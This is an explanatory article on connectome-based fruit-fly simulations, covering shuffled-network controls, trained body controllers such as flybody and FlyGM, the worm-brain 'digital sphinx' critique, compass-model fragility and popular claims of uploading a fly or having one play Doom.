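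The original experiments also support him. In a smaller arena with three sources, Minnick and colleagues fixed the valence themselves. The fly without a mushroom body then found all three sources instead of none, and the rewired fly found 2.55 on average instead of 0.10. When they held the intact fly's valence at zero, it walked normally but found no sources. They acknowledge in their discussion that these results do not show that the connectome computes the turn. The two preprints therefore agree on the main facts but disagree on whether "navigation needs the measured wiring" describes them fairly.

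Muñoz Arias has the better case. In the intact fly, the output neurons averaged between 153.7 and 154.9 spikes per time step in each of the 180 runs, wherever the fly was heading. A signal that steady can prompt the body to approach smells in general, but it can't determine which way the body goes. The replay experiment doesn't change this, because replaying the commands cuts the rule off from the odour as well as the network.

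The size of the valence also depends on how the modeller scales it. Minnick and colleagues chose a fixed divisor so that the intact network would have a valence of 1.44, and used the same divisor for the rewired networks. Muñoz Arias ran the loop with MaleCNS, the male connectome, and calibrated the divisor separately for each network. With that calibration, the shuffled male networks had a valence of 1.27 and reached 23.6 sources, compared with 19.7 for the intact male network.

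Still, the female network's valence does come from its wiring. Signals from the smell neurons pass through several layers of cells before reaching the output neurons, and in the rewired network most of that activity disappears. The experiment shows that BANC's wiring can carry a strong "approach" signal to the right cells.

The same rule affects the preprint's learning result. Minnick and colleagues let a simulated dopamine signal weaken the synapses onto some of the output neurons while the fly foraged. After six training episodes, the valence fell from 1.41 to −0.33. The rule reverses the turn when the valence is negative, and none of the 20 trained flies reached the odour. But flies that received the dopamine signal without any odour avoided it just as much, so the trained flies had not learned to associate the odour with the dopamine signal.

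The cause was that unrealistically many of the network's smell-coding neurons fire, even without an odour. When the team scaled down the one class of synapse responsible, dopamine alone had no effect on whether the flies reached the odour, but odour and dopamine together still made all 20 flies avoid it. Avoidance also depended on how the team read the network's output. When they added up the spikes of all the output neurons, instead of subtracting those of the avoidance neurons, at least 19 of the 20 trained flies still went to the odour.

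### Five ways to shuffle a connectome

A shuffle of the whole nervous system is an easy control to pass, so Muñoz Arias compared each connectome with null networks shuffled at five levels. Every shuffled connection keeps its source neuron, and all methods except the last also keep the connection's synapse count.

| Level | What happens to each connection |
|---|---|
| R0 | It can go to any neuron in the nervous system |
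| R1 | It goes to a neuron of the same broad class, such as the interneurons of the left nerve cord |
| R2 | It goes to a neuron of the same cell type |
| R2seg | It goes to a neuron of the same type in the same leg segment |
| W | It keeps its target, but each neuron's synapse counts change places among its connections |

Suppose a touch neuron in the left front leg has 30 synapses onto one motor neuron and 3 onto another. Under R0, the 30 synapses might end up in the eye. Under R2seg, they go to another motor neuron of the same type for the same leg. Under W, both connections stay, but the strong one may become weak and the weak one strong. If a behaviour persists under R2 but not under R1, it needs connections between the right types of cell but not between the exact cells.

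R2 is less precise for the female than for the male because many neurons in BANC have no assigned type, and Muñoz Arias could shuffle those only within their broad class.

He counts a result as dependent on the wiring if the real network falls outside the range of the shuffled ones. With five shuffled networks this is a weak test, because a real network no different from the others would be the highest or lowest of the six a third of the time (2/6). With ten shuffled networks the chance falls to 2/11, or 18 per cent. He therefore treats a single such result as an indication and looks for agreement across several tests.

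### Feeding, a leg reflex and an escape signal

Feeding gave the clearest result. When Muñoz Arias put sugar on the tip of the proboscis, the proboscis extended in all five runs with each connectome, after 54 to 81 milliseconds in the male and 75 to 306 in the female. MN9 stopped firing under R0 and R1 and almost stopped under W, but kept firing under R2. Feeding therefore depends on connections between the right cell types, with roughly the right numbers of synapses, but not on the exact partners within each type.

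Real flies also extend the proboscis when their legs touch sugar, and neither connectome reproduced this. Signals from the sugar neurons in the legs take three or four steps to reach MN9, while those from the mouthparts take two. Both preprints report this failure, so it probably comes from the model rather than one laboratory's choices. A real fly may use stronger synapses on this route, or chemical signals that the model leaves out.

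A second function was a resistance reflex. When something bends a fly's leg, sensors at the joint excite the motor neurons that push back. Muñoz Arias tested this by briefly applying a force to the joint between the leg's two long segments and comparing how far the joint moved with the motors on and off. With the motors on, it moved 73 per cent as far as with them off in the male, and 88 per cent as far in the female. The male's motor neurons resisted in both directions, but the female's resisted in only one.

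The reflex changed under R2 and W in most of the tests, so it seems to depend on each neuron's exact partners and on the synapse counts. It persisted in almost every test that replaced the simulated muscles with other actuators. But whether it appears at all depends partly on Muñoz Arias's guess that the leg sensors can fire at up to 200 Hz. When he set the limit to 100 Hz, there was no reflex.

To test escape, he showed the walking fly a dark disc expanding on one side. In the male, the giant fibre on that side fired at 114 to 123 Hz, and a detector he had added signalled take-off from these spikes in every run. Discs moving away never triggered it. In the female, the detector never signalled take-off. The detector is a stand-in, and he adjusted it after early tests because a single spike could cause a false alarm in the first version.

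The vision also relied partly on training, because images from the fly's eyes passed through Lappalainen and colleagues' trained model of the visual system before reaching the connectome.

It is also unclear how much the escape signal depends on the detailed wiring. In a later test with all the senses switched on, the male signalled take-off in response to a looming disc in all 20 runs, but so did every R2 and W network in every run. A rotating striped drum, which is no threat to a fly, triggered take-off in 18 of 20 runs. Muñoz Arias lists looming take-off among the results that need the real wiring, but these tests support that only at the level of cell types, if at all.

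### A rhythm without a walk

Many animals can walk without instructions from the brain because they have a central pattern generator, a circuit that produces a rhythm without rhythmic input. Biologists had never identified the cells that form one for walking. According to The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies*, two studies now suggest that a dedicated network in the fly's nerve cord lets even headless flies walk.

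Pugliese, Chou and colleagues searched for the circuit that generates the walking rhythm by running nerve-cord connectomes as rate models, in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking* (2025, published in *Nature* in 2026). *ApproxBrain* (2026) describes a released fly walking model of this type. The model has 4,604 neurons from a male nerve cord, including 144 motor neurons. A pulse of current into one descending neuron, DNg100, starts the activity. Because this input isn't rhythmic, any rhythm must come from the circuit. A run succeeds if the motor neurons score at least 0.5 on a measure of how regularly they oscillate.

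Muñoz Arias applied Pugliese and colleagues' equations to the leg circuits in the female (BANC) and male (MaleCNS) wiring diagrams. On average, 5.25 of the six leg circuits oscillated in the male and three in the female, at 11 to 14 cycles per second. When the model used spiking neurons instead, at most 5 per cent of 4,320 runs produced a rhythm.

For the comparison with null networks, he chose settings at which an average of 4.75 leg circuits oscillated in both flies. Under R2, the number fell to between 0 and 2.75. This drop does not prove that the exact wiring matters, because R2 can move a connection from one leg to another. Under R2seg, which keeps every connection in its own leg segment, between 1.25 and 5.25 circuits oscillated, a range that includes the real network's 4.75. Shuffling the synapse counts almost abolished the rhythm. The circuit therefore needs the right cell types within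 the right leg, with the right numbers of synapses, but does not seem to need the exact cells.

A rhythm in each leg is not enough for walking. When Muñoz Arias connected the motor neurons to the body, the fly could not stand. Its body stayed at the height of a limp fly, 0.75 to 0.86 millimetres, compared with 1.1 to 1.5 when he replayed a standing posture. With sensory feedback on, the front legs alternated properly in at least 88 per cent of runs, but the six legs never coordinated, and the fly tipped over. To study walking, he had to use NeuroMechFly's controller as a stand-in, with three types of descending neuron controlling when the fly went forward, turned or backed up.

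Flight gave similar results. In a different body model, spikes from the flight motor neurons could power the wings and lift the fly, and stimulating the descending neuron DNa04 produced turning forces in the right direction. But the free-flying body tipped past 45 degrees within 28 to 245 milliseconds. An added controller kept it upright for at most about half a second, and only a flight controller trained by other researchers kept it in the air.

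Muñoz Arias suggests three reasons why coordination did not emerge. Synapse counts may be poor substitutes for synaptic strengths. The model lacks neuromodulation, plasticity and most gap junctions. The simulated body may also be inaccurate. In free flight, for example, it lost half of its rotation within about half a wingbeat, whereas a real fly takes about two wingbeats, so the nervous system would face a different control problem. His experiments cannot separate these explanations, so it would be premature to rule out that the same wiring could produce coordination with a better model of the neurons or the body.

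His fly also failed to find odours when he removed the hand-written help. With only descending neurons to steer it, it reached 5.0 of the 32 sources with the female connectome and 3.9 with the male. Replaying its movements without the senses did about as well, at 4.4 and 4.9, so the few successes came from the shape of its path, not smell. A source 15 millimetres away produced a difference of less than 1 per cent between the antennae, too small for either network to steer by. The rule in the other preprint responds fully to a difference half that size.

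### What exact wiring adds to connection statistics

The null networks show that some functions need only the right cell types and others need more. In *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, Therianos (2026), an independent researcher, also used null networks, but to study the general behaviour of a whole brain without a body. He ran the 2,825 most interconnected neurons of the fly larva's brain as a simple rate model with no fitted parameters and compared it with 1,000 rewired versions that kept each neuron's number of connections and total outgoing weight.

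Most of the model's overall behaviour persisted after the rewiring. On a measure of how much the network can amplify activity in a single step compared with the long run, the real wiring scored 1.325, the rewired versions averaged 1.309, and a completely random network scored 2.079. Under full input, the real and rewired networks could also sustain nearly the same number of independent patterns of activity. Both properties come mostly from the numbers and strengths of the connections, but a modeller who found either in a connectome simulation could easily credit it to the exact wiring.

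The wiring mattered much more for where activity went. Therianos fed a little random input into the network and counted the neurons that became active.

| Network | Share of neurons active |
|---|---|
| Completely random | 100% |
| Rewired, keeping connection numbers and outgoing weights | 66.8% |
| Rewired, also keeping the connections between cell classes | 39.2% |
| Real wiring | 19.9% |

The real wiring keeps inactive about 80 per cent of the neurons that a random network would activate. The numbers and weights of connections account for 33 of those 80 percentage points, the pattern of connections between cell classes for 28, and the exact placement of connections within classes for 19. Most of that last share involves the mushroom body, where 6.5 per cent of the Kenyon cells became active with the real wiring, compared with 95 per cent when Therianos preserved only the pattern of connections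 between classes.

He also withdrew two claims that had looked convincing at first. The first was that the real wiring seemed to expand smell signals better than all 30 rewired versions. This was true only of the best of three runs, and the average fell well within the range of the rewired networks. The second was an effect in the lateral horn, a second smell centre, which disappeared when he compared it with random groups of neurons of the same size.

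In this study, "active" describes the behaviour of a mathematical model that nobody has checked against recordings from larvae. The choice of model can reverse the effect of rewiring. In a typical rewired version of Therianos's larva, 98 per cent of the mushroom body became active, whereas in Minnick and colleagues' rewired adult fly only 2 per cent did. The larval and adult brains differ, but the neuron models probably explain much of the contrast. Rewiring spreads the input thinly over many cells. Therianos's neurons have no firing threshold, so they still pass weak input on, while spiking neurons pass nothing on unless their input reaches the threshold.

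## What does training add, and why can a lifelike result mislead?

Without training, the fly's wiring can extend a simulated proboscis and produce a rhythm in each leg, but the body falls over. To make a simulated fly walk or fly convincingly, researchers often train an artificial neural network to control it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score for the result, and adjusts the network so that high-scoring actions become more likely. *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a 2025 review, points out that movements learned purely by trial and error can look unnatural. Many groups therefore score the network on how closely it matches recorded animal movements, or train it to copy a controller that already works.

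### flybody

In *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to make one simulated body both walk and fly realistically. Siwanowicz photographed the parts of an adult female fly under a microscope and built an accurate model of its outer body and joints. The model, called flybody, runs in MuJoCo, the physics engine that NeuroMechFly also uses. The team then trained a network to reproduce the recorded movements of real flies. Vaxenburg told HHMI Janelia that the trained network is "like a little brain that controls the fly's movements".

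The walking network is an ordinary artificial neural network and contains no fly wiring. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which builds on flybody, describes its layout. It has four layers of 512 units, none of which corresponds to a neuron in a fly. At each step it receives 741 numbers and sends out 59 commands, mostly to the joints and the sticky feet.

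Of the 741 inputs, 455 describe the path and orientation the body should follow. Each position takes three numbers and each orientation four, so this is enough for 65 points along the path. The network therefore only has to work out how to move the legs so that the body follows a given path, while a fly's nervous system also has to choose the path.

Flight uses a smaller network of three 256-unit layers and a stand-in generator that supplies the basic wing beat. The network speeds up or slows down the beat and adds corrections.

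### A controller shaped like a fly's brain

Jin and colleagues at Tsinghua University replaced flybody's ordinary network with FlyGM (Fly-connectomic Graph Model), whose connections come from FlyWire's map of a female fly's brain. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Neural Networks Enable Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Drosophila* presented an earlier version, flyGNN, and reported walking and turning but not flight.

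Each model neuron holds 32 numbers instead of a single voltage or firing rate. For walking, a trained encoder first compresses 1,253 measurements, including small images from both eyes, into 32 numbers and feeds them to the sensory neurons. Signals then pass through the connectome according to

M = W H,  h_v ← f(M_v, η_v)

Here H holds the current state of every neuron, and W is the table of signed synapse counts, so M_v is the weighted sum of the inputs to neuron v. A small network f, the same for all neurons, turns that sum into the neuron's new state h_v. The numbers in η_v are specific to each neuron and represent properties missing from the map, such as excitability. A trained decoder turns the states of the brain's output neurons into commands for the body.

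Training sets the encoder, the decoder, f and every η_v, leaving only W fixed. FlyGM first learned to copy the actions of flybody's walking and flight networks, then improved through reinforcement learning.

The trained parts do many things differently from a fly's nervous system. FlyWire's map has no nerve cord, so the decoder must replace all the circuits between the brain and the leg muscles. The encoder sends the same 32 numbers to every sensory neuron, so a taste neuron receives information about leg joints and vision. FlyGM also treats glutamate as excitatory. When Shiu and colleagues made that change to their untrained model, bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding.

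FlyGM nevertheless walked, turned and flew, and it followed its target more accurately than the alternatives. The table gives the average angle error in degrees. Both turns are at 3 centimetres per second.

| Controller | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Turn, 4 rad/s | Turn, 7 rad/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyGM | 4.96 | 5.57 | 6.36 | 8.29 |
| FlyGM without synapse counts or signs | 4.91 | 5.90 | 6.93 | 11.00 |
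| Ordinary network | 6.76 | 7.18 | 8.85 | 13.90 |
| Rewired connectome | 7.84 | 7.77 | 9.72 | 13.55 |
| Random network | 12.11 | 11.33 | 17.45 | 125.36 |

The rewired connectome is the most useful comparison because it keeps each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections. FlyGM's error was 28 to 39 per cent lower than the rewired connectome's. However, Jin and colleagues gave every connection in the rewired and random networks the same strength, while FlyGM had real synapse counts and signs. The version of FlyGM without those counts and signs is a fairer match, and its error was still 19 to 37 per cent lower.

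The comparison with the ordinary network is less informative. That network has the same four layers as the flybody network that all the controllers were copying, so a network of this kind can evidently do the task. The ordinary network's higher error probably reflects this particular training procedure. FlyGM also received more than twice the reward of five standard designs for networks on graphs, but memory limits restricted those designs to between 4 and 16 numbers per neuron, while FlyGM used 32.

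The results suggest that the fly's wiring is a good layout for learning to control a fly's body, at least with this procedure. They don't show that FlyGM's neurons have the same functions as the fly's. Jin and colleagues found that sensory, central and motor neurons developed distinct patterns of activity, which they consider consistent with experiments. But they used the random network as the control, and a rewired connectome might show the same patterns.

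### A worm's brain in a fly's body

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) gave a fly's body the nervous system of a worm to show how little a realistic walk can prove. They modeled the 302 neurons of *C. elegans*, using synapse counts as connection strengths and each neuron's transmitter to determine the signs. The model neurons respond smoothly, as most worm neurons do. They did not train any of the connections or cell properties.

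The body was flybody, which has 42 motors for its six legs and provides 148 readings of joint angles, body position and how fast these are changing. The team mixed the readings at random and fed them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of whether each neuron detects touch, chemicals or posture in a real worm.

The team trained only the connection from the worm's motor neurons to the fly's legs. This connection was an artificial network that compressed the motor neurons' activity into 16 numbers and converted them into forces at the joints. The team trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching the joint movements of real walking flies.

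The model walked very realistically, with lifelike joint movements and coordination between the legs. But Brunton and colleagues call their own model "scientifically meaningless". Worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons in total.

They conclude from it that reinforcement learning can fit movements well enough to succeed even when the biology built into the model is incomplete or wrong. They also conclude that an unrealistic interface makes the whole model meaningless, even if the brain and body models are each accurate. In their view, the worm's connectome supplied only a rich mixture of signals for the trained network to draw on. Engineers call this reservoir computing, and a randomly connected network can serve as the reservoir.

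Brunton and colleagues did not test that last claim. *eLife* published the paper in August 2026 with three reviews, and its editors judged the evidence for the basic point solid but asked for more analysis. One reviewer wanted the team to replace the worm's connectome with a random network, a shuffled connectome or some simpler system. If the fly still walked, that would support the reservoir explanation.

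Two reviewers thought the worm's wiring might itself contribute to the walking. Worm crawling and fly walking are both rhythmic, so training may have mapped a useful rhythm from the worm's circuits onto the fly's legs. Brunton and colleagues attribute the rhythm in the model's neurons to feedback from the stepping legs. Cutting that feedback would show whether the worm's circuits can sustain a rhythm without it. One of the two reviewers also doubted that a worm's connectome would do as well at a less rhythmic task, such as navigating by sight.

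The missing controls matter for the claim about the worm's wiring, but not much for the main lesson. Even if that wiring did supply a rhythm, someone watching only the walk could not tell that the brain came from another species.

One reviewer saw the paper mainly as a reply to Eon Systems' claim to have uploaded a fly. But the reviewer argued that the criticism applies equally to carefully documented academic models that use reinforcement learning, and to any trained model with many adjustable numbers. The reviewer also noted that such training could be defended as a stand-in for the tuning a nervous system goes through as an animal develops. That defence would justify adjusting the strength of a fly's synapses, but not using a decoder that can produce fly-like walking from a worm's neurons.

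### Does the fly's wiring help a network learn?

FlyGM's lower error seems to conflict with Dhiman's finding that the fly's visual wiring loses its early learning advantage under fair controls. Dhiman trained networks to report the direction of a moving edge. Without those controls, the connectome's average error after five training steps was 0.514 and a random network's was 0.698. Starting both from the same untrained values was enough to put the random network ahead by 0.002. When the connectome was compared with five rewired versions, with three random starts for each, its error averaged 0.5155 and theirs averaged 0.5172, practically a tie.

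This is a weak test of whether the wiring helps learning, though. The longest runs had ten training steps. If the software averages the error over the network's two outputs, as is usual, a network that always answered zero would score 0.5, so neither network had learned anything useful yet. The "rewired" networks also kept most of the real wiring. Dhiman made 250,000 swaps, each of which moved two of the 1.5 million connections, so at least two thirds of them stayed where they were.

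Jin and colleagues trained their networks for much longer, on a task that involves the whole brain. Their result is better evidence that wiring can affect learning, but it depends on what their rewiring changed.

### How a shuffle creates shortcuts

Park (2026), in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, found a case in which the result depended on the choice of shuffle. Park compressed the FlyWire brain into 512 groups of neurons and 1,000 Kenyon cells, and used it to control simple agents that look for food in a flat, square world. In each population of 512 agents, the fittest reproduced for 600 generations, with small random changes to their brains. Some populations started from the compressed brain and others from shuffled versions of it.

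Late in the run, the shuffled brains overtook the real one, finishing about 0.2 units higher in fitness, a score based mainly on food and survival. Park had registered average fitness over the whole run as the main measure, and it showed no detectable difference.

The shuffles had given the agents a shortcut from smell to movement. In the compressed connectome, signals from the smell neurons usually take three steps to reach the descending neurons that control movement, and only 0.012 per cent of the smell neurons' output goes to them directly. After a standard shuffle, nearly 11 per cent did. This is about what chance would produce, because 53 of the 512 groups (10.4 per cent) are descending neurons. An agent with this shortcut can react to food smells almost immediately.

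Park then used shuffles that kept every connection out of a sensory neuron and every connection into a descending neuron, and changed only the wiring in between. The real brain now did better than one type of shuffle by 0.002 and worse than the other by 0.074. Both differences fall within the margin of 0.10 that Park treated as equivalent, although the second would fail a margin of 0.075.

To check the explanation, Park added shortcuts to the real brain. Final fitness rose steadily with the share of smell output that went directly to descending neurons, from 2.37 in the unmodified brain to 2.54 at 1 per cent and 2.93 at 10 per cent. Rewiring the same sensory and motor connections equally often without creating shortcuts left fitness almost unchanged, and the brain with the highest share of shortcuts finished 0.60 above this control. This is strong evidence that the shortcuts caused the advantage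 in this model.

The effect would probably be smaller in a full-sized brain. Roughly 1,300 of the fly brain's 140,000 neurons are descending neurons, so a random shuffle of targets would send them about 1 per cent of the smell output. Park's agents also never learned to associate particular smells with food, which is one of the real circuit's functions. The work is a preprint by one author, who used an AI coding assistant to write the code and draft the text.

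Park's finding makes the comparison between FlyGM and its rewired version harder to interpret. The rewiring kept each neuron's number of connections but not the routes between sensory and output neurons. Those routes, rather than the wiring deeper in the brain, may explain most of FlyGM's lower error. A shuffle that preserves the routes would test this. Most of the five shuffles that Muñoz Arias used would also avoid new shortcuts, because they keep each connection's target within its class.

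### A compass that fails after a 1 per cent change

Even a model with the right wiring may depend on chance details of how researchers reconstructed it. *Reconstruction Differences Rival Individual Differences in the Fly Compass Connectome* (Yad and Nabila, 2026) studies the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing. Its neurons act like a ring, and the position of a patch of activity on the ring represents the fly's heading. The patch persists in the dark, so the circuit works as a short-term memory.

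In an earlier study, Yad trained networks with this wiring to remember a heading. The real wiring from the male fly had a median error of 1.7 degrees and did better than 29 of 30 random networks. It also beat 24 of 30 rewired networks that kept each neuron's number of connections, but this is weak evidence of an advantage, because wiring no different from the rewired networks would do at least that well about 23 per cent of the time.

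Yad and Nabila then measured how much the real connectomes differ. They compared maps of the compass circuit from four flies, along with five alternative versions of those maps that differed only in how software had detected or filtered the synapses, or in how much proofreading had been done. On a scale where 0 means identical wiring patterns, different flies were 0.108 to 0.212 apart. Two maps of the same fly made with different synapse detectors were 0.084 to 0.090 apart. A difference between two connectomes may therefore come from the software as much as from the flies.

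The trained models were very sensitive to such differences. With their own wiring, they remembered a heading for 40 steps with an error of 0.3 to 1.6 degrees. When Yad and Nabila made every connection 1 per cent stronger or weaker, the error rose to between 10 and 28 degrees.

To hold any heading without drifting, the network has to be balanced almost perfectly. If the network's activity sits slightly away from a stable heading, each step multiplies the distance by some number λ. When λ is exactly 1, the heading stays put. If a small change lowers λ to 0.99, after 40 steps the distance is

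0.99^40 ≈ 0.67

times what it was. A heading that started 45 degrees from the nearest stable one would drift by about 15 degrees. In the trained networks, the typical λ was between 0.998 and 1.014.

A model trained on one fly's wiring failed on another's, with a median error of 82 to 92 degrees, compared with 90 for random guessing. Yad and Nabila then trained sturdier networks by adding random disturbances. These networks were less precise on their own wiring and still transferred badly. They also tried to repair each transferred network by retraining about 30 numbers, one for each cell type.

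| Moved to | Median error at first | After retraining 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Same fly, synapses filtered differently | 45° | 8° |
| Same fly, different synapse detector | 83° | 61° |
| Different fly | 88° | 57° |

After the repair, switching to a map from a different synapse detector did about as much damage as switching to a map from a different fly. This part of the study was exploratory, and only one fly had maps from two detectors. The networks also did just one task, and other kinds of model may be sturdier. In living flies, the compass drifts gradually in the dark and visual cues appear to correct it, so a real fly doesn't need the perfect balance that training produced.

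Yad and Nabila recommend two simple checks for any trained connectome model: changing all its weights by 1 per cent, and running it on a second reconstruction of the same circuit. A model that fails either check may still do its task well, but its learned values are a poor guide to those in a fly.

### What a trained model has to predict

One reviewer of the digital sphinx asked how, if the model had contained a fly's brain and sensible sensory wiring, its makers could have discovered that it was useless. A good first test would be to rewire the brain and retrain the whole system. But even if the rewired version walked worse, the original might still work quite differently from a fly.

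A trained model provides evidence about the fly only if it correctly predicts something it wasn't trained on. Lappalainen and colleagues' visual-system network, trained only on film clips, is the best example so far. Researchers could test a trained walking model in the same way, by checking whether it predicts the activity of identified neurons during a step or a turn better than rewired networks trained to walk equally well.

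The interface must also let the neurons' activity determine some of the movement. In November 2026, researchers at Janelia showed a fly model with 96 leg muscles matched to motor neurons, and reported activity resembling that of live flies. This design is more promising than a free decoder, because a motor neuron that fires at the wrong moment will pull on the wrong muscle. The work has not been peer reviewed. The resemblance is weaker evidence if the recordings were used to fit the model, or if a shuffled connectome would produce it too.

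Predicting what happens when someone activates or silences a neuron is harder still. Researchers could, for example, activate the steering neuron DNa02 on one side of a trained model such as FlyGM and see whether the body turns towards that side, as a real fly does. They could not run this test on the digital sphinx, because it has no DNa02.

One correct turn would mean little, since a model that guessed would be right half the time. A model that guessed would get the turns right for ten different neurons only once in 1,024 attempts. The result would be more convincing if it held when the researchers retrained the model from a new random start and when they used a second fly's map, and if the rewired networks failed the same test. Correct predictions about neurons that nobody has yet tested in living flies would be the most convincing, provided the researchers published them before doing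 the experiment.

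## Has a fruit fly been uploaded?

Two sets of fly simulations reached a mass audience in 2026. In March, Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly that crosses a sandpit towards slices of banana, stops to clean itself and then eats. In September, within days of MaleCNS's release, programmers were using the male fly's wiring to play video games and trade bitcoin.

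Uploading a fly would mean moving a particular fly into a computer, so that the copy could carry on from where the fly left off. This is a stronger claim than simulating a fly's brain, or even emulating one, because an emulation could represent a typical fly rather than a particular one. Neither the video nor the games provide good evidence of an upload.

### From sugar to footsteps

A couple of days after the video appeared, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". An announcement that Human Progress reprinted from The Innermost Loop described "multiple distinct behaviors driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". It also gave the underlying brain model's accuracy as 95 per cent, but that figure at best covers yes-or-no predictions about a few circuits.

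The company explained how the fly works in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Its engineers joined three existing parts: Shiu and colleagues' spiking model of the FlyWire brain, Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the visual system, and the NeuroMechFly body. Shiu himself now works at Eon. The program runs the brain for 15 milliseconds, then the body for 15 milliseconds, and repeats. A taste of sugar turns into movement as follows:

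| Step | What happens | What supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The leg or proboscis touches sugar, and taste neurons fire | A rule that Eon wrote |
| 2 | Activity spreads through about 140,000 model neurons | The FlyWire map, with the 2024 model's equations |
| 3 | The program reads oDN1 for forward speed, DNa01 and DNa02 for turning, and MN9 for feeding | Eon's selection, based on experiments in living flies |
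| 4 | The firing becomes a command, such as a walking speed | A conversion that Eon set by hand |
| 5 | The legs step | NeuroMechFly's walking controllers, slightly modified |
| 6 | The fly's new position changes what it tastes | The simulated body and arena |

Only the second step comes from the brain map. Grooming works the same way, starting with virtual dust on the antennae and ending with a controller that moves the forelegs.

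The brain model influences when the fly walks, turns, grooms or eats, but it does not specify how the six legs move, because FlyWire's map lacks the nerve cord. Eon compares the descending neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let an observer predict the car's path without modelling the engine. The comparison is fair, but it also means that the lifelike walk in the video is evidence about NeuroMechFly's controllers and provides almost none about the connectome.

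The link between brain and body is narrow as well. A fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, and Eon reads a handful of them. A neuron that fires 60 times a second fires an average of 0.9 times in each 15-millisecond step, so a single reading shows little more than whether the cell fired, unless the program averages over several steps. Eon acknowledges that 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours. Vision contributes even less, and Eon calls the visual activity "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does.

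It is harder to tell what guides the fly to the banana. Eon says the fly follows taste cues that viewers can't see, and that DNa01 and DNa02 turn its body. Outsiders can't rule out a hand-written steering rule, like the one in Minnick and colleagues' foraging experiment, without the code that connects Eon's brain model to the body. According to The Decoder, Eon had released the code for the brain model as of March, but not the code for that connection.

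Srinivas Turaga, a group leader at Janelia, made a related objection in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. He said that a random network might also produce a walking fly if connected to NeuroMechFly in the same way, and that without published methods nobody can tell whether Eon's model does better. The article reports that Eon used reinforcement learning to join the parts, whereas Eon describes hand-set conversions and controllers trained by imitation. Turaga's objection holds either way, because NeuroMechFly can walk without a brain.

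*You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* describes a hobbyist's attempt to rebuild the fly without the missing code. In about three days, the hobbyist connected Eon's brain model to NeuroMechFly and got a fly that hopped and shuffled forwards. At first, the sugar neurons seemed to be making it walk, as if it had chosen to approach food, but the program was directly stimulating P9, a neuron that triggers forward walking. When the hobbyist tried to make the fly groom, its front legs flailed. The hobbyist believes that Eon also forced P9 to fire, but Eon names oDN1 as its neuron for forward speed, so this remains unconfirmed. The episode shows how easily even the person building such a model can mistake an engineer's input for the animal's decision.

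Eon's engineers acknowledge most of these limits. They write that the model largely lacks plasticity, learning, hormonal changes and internal states such as hunger. Looming objects activate the model's escape neurons, but the team had not yet connected the escape response to the body. They also warn that their results don't prove wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does. Shiu told The Transmitter that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Kenneth Hayworth, who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation and advised Eon privately, says he told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026).

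*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that far more people saw Andregg's sentence than will read the technical account.

### A fly brain plays Doom

The September programmers had a better map, MaleCNS, which includes the nerve cord. Mineault calls its inclusion a potential game changer for simulations. The programmers also had AI coding tools that can build a simulation from a few prompts. In Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026), a New York Times story, Princeton research scientist Arie Matsliah attributes part of the craze to these tools.

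Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, showed a simulated fly in Minecraft on 5 September, two days after the map's release. Alex Wormuth, a software engineer in Tulsa, showed one in the shooting game Doom on 6 September, and the developer Jessica Paquette showed one in Super Mario 64 on 7 September. Other people had their flies park a car, dance to "YMCA" or play Beat Saber, a game of slicing blocks in time to music. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported that Wormuth and Paquette both made their code public.

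*Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*, an article on the Russian games site PlayGround.ru, describes Wormuth's project, Doomfly. Each frame of the game becomes 3,335 brightness signals and 811 colour signals to the model's light-sensing cells. Activity spreads through the network, and a program converts it into moving, turning and shooting. When the character is hurt, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons called PPL101, which changes the strength of almost 4,200 connections onto MBON11, an output neuron of the mushroom body.

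Doomfly therefore uses scripts for input and output, with the connectome between them, and damage changes only a tiny share of the connectome's millions of connections. Doomfly doesn't seem to have mastered the game. Wormuth says he has no evidence that the model learns to survive longer, and an earlier version failed his conditioning tests. Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026) reports that the character was still dying after thousands of rounds. Wormuth told the New York Times that the fly had killed an enemy but probably hadn't learned that it needs to do so to win. Random key presses would sometimes kill an enemy too.

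Even if the fly's score began to rise, Wormuth would need controls to show why. He could run a shuffled connectome with the same scripts, or deliver the dopamine pulses at random times instead of after damage. The second control matters because in Minnick and colleagues' foraging fly, dopamine changed behaviour just as much when there was no odour to learn about.

Paquette's project uses the same basic arrangement. In her video, Mario jumps and repeatedly runs into a wall. She said that GPT Astra, an OpenAI model, wrote all the code and that she did it just for fun, so it shouldn't be judged as an experiment. But it makes the script's role easy to see. The script sets which neural activity counts as a jump, and if it assigned that activity to a different button, the same brain would make Mario do something else. Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, nevertheless took these demonstrations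 as showing that a mapped brain can produce "functional decisions".

The Beat Saber fly's skill came from training. Its author said that the model was overtrained on one track and does not generalise to others. A player who has memorised a song's movements doesn't need to watch the blocks, and Mineault adds that the model makes little use of what it sees.

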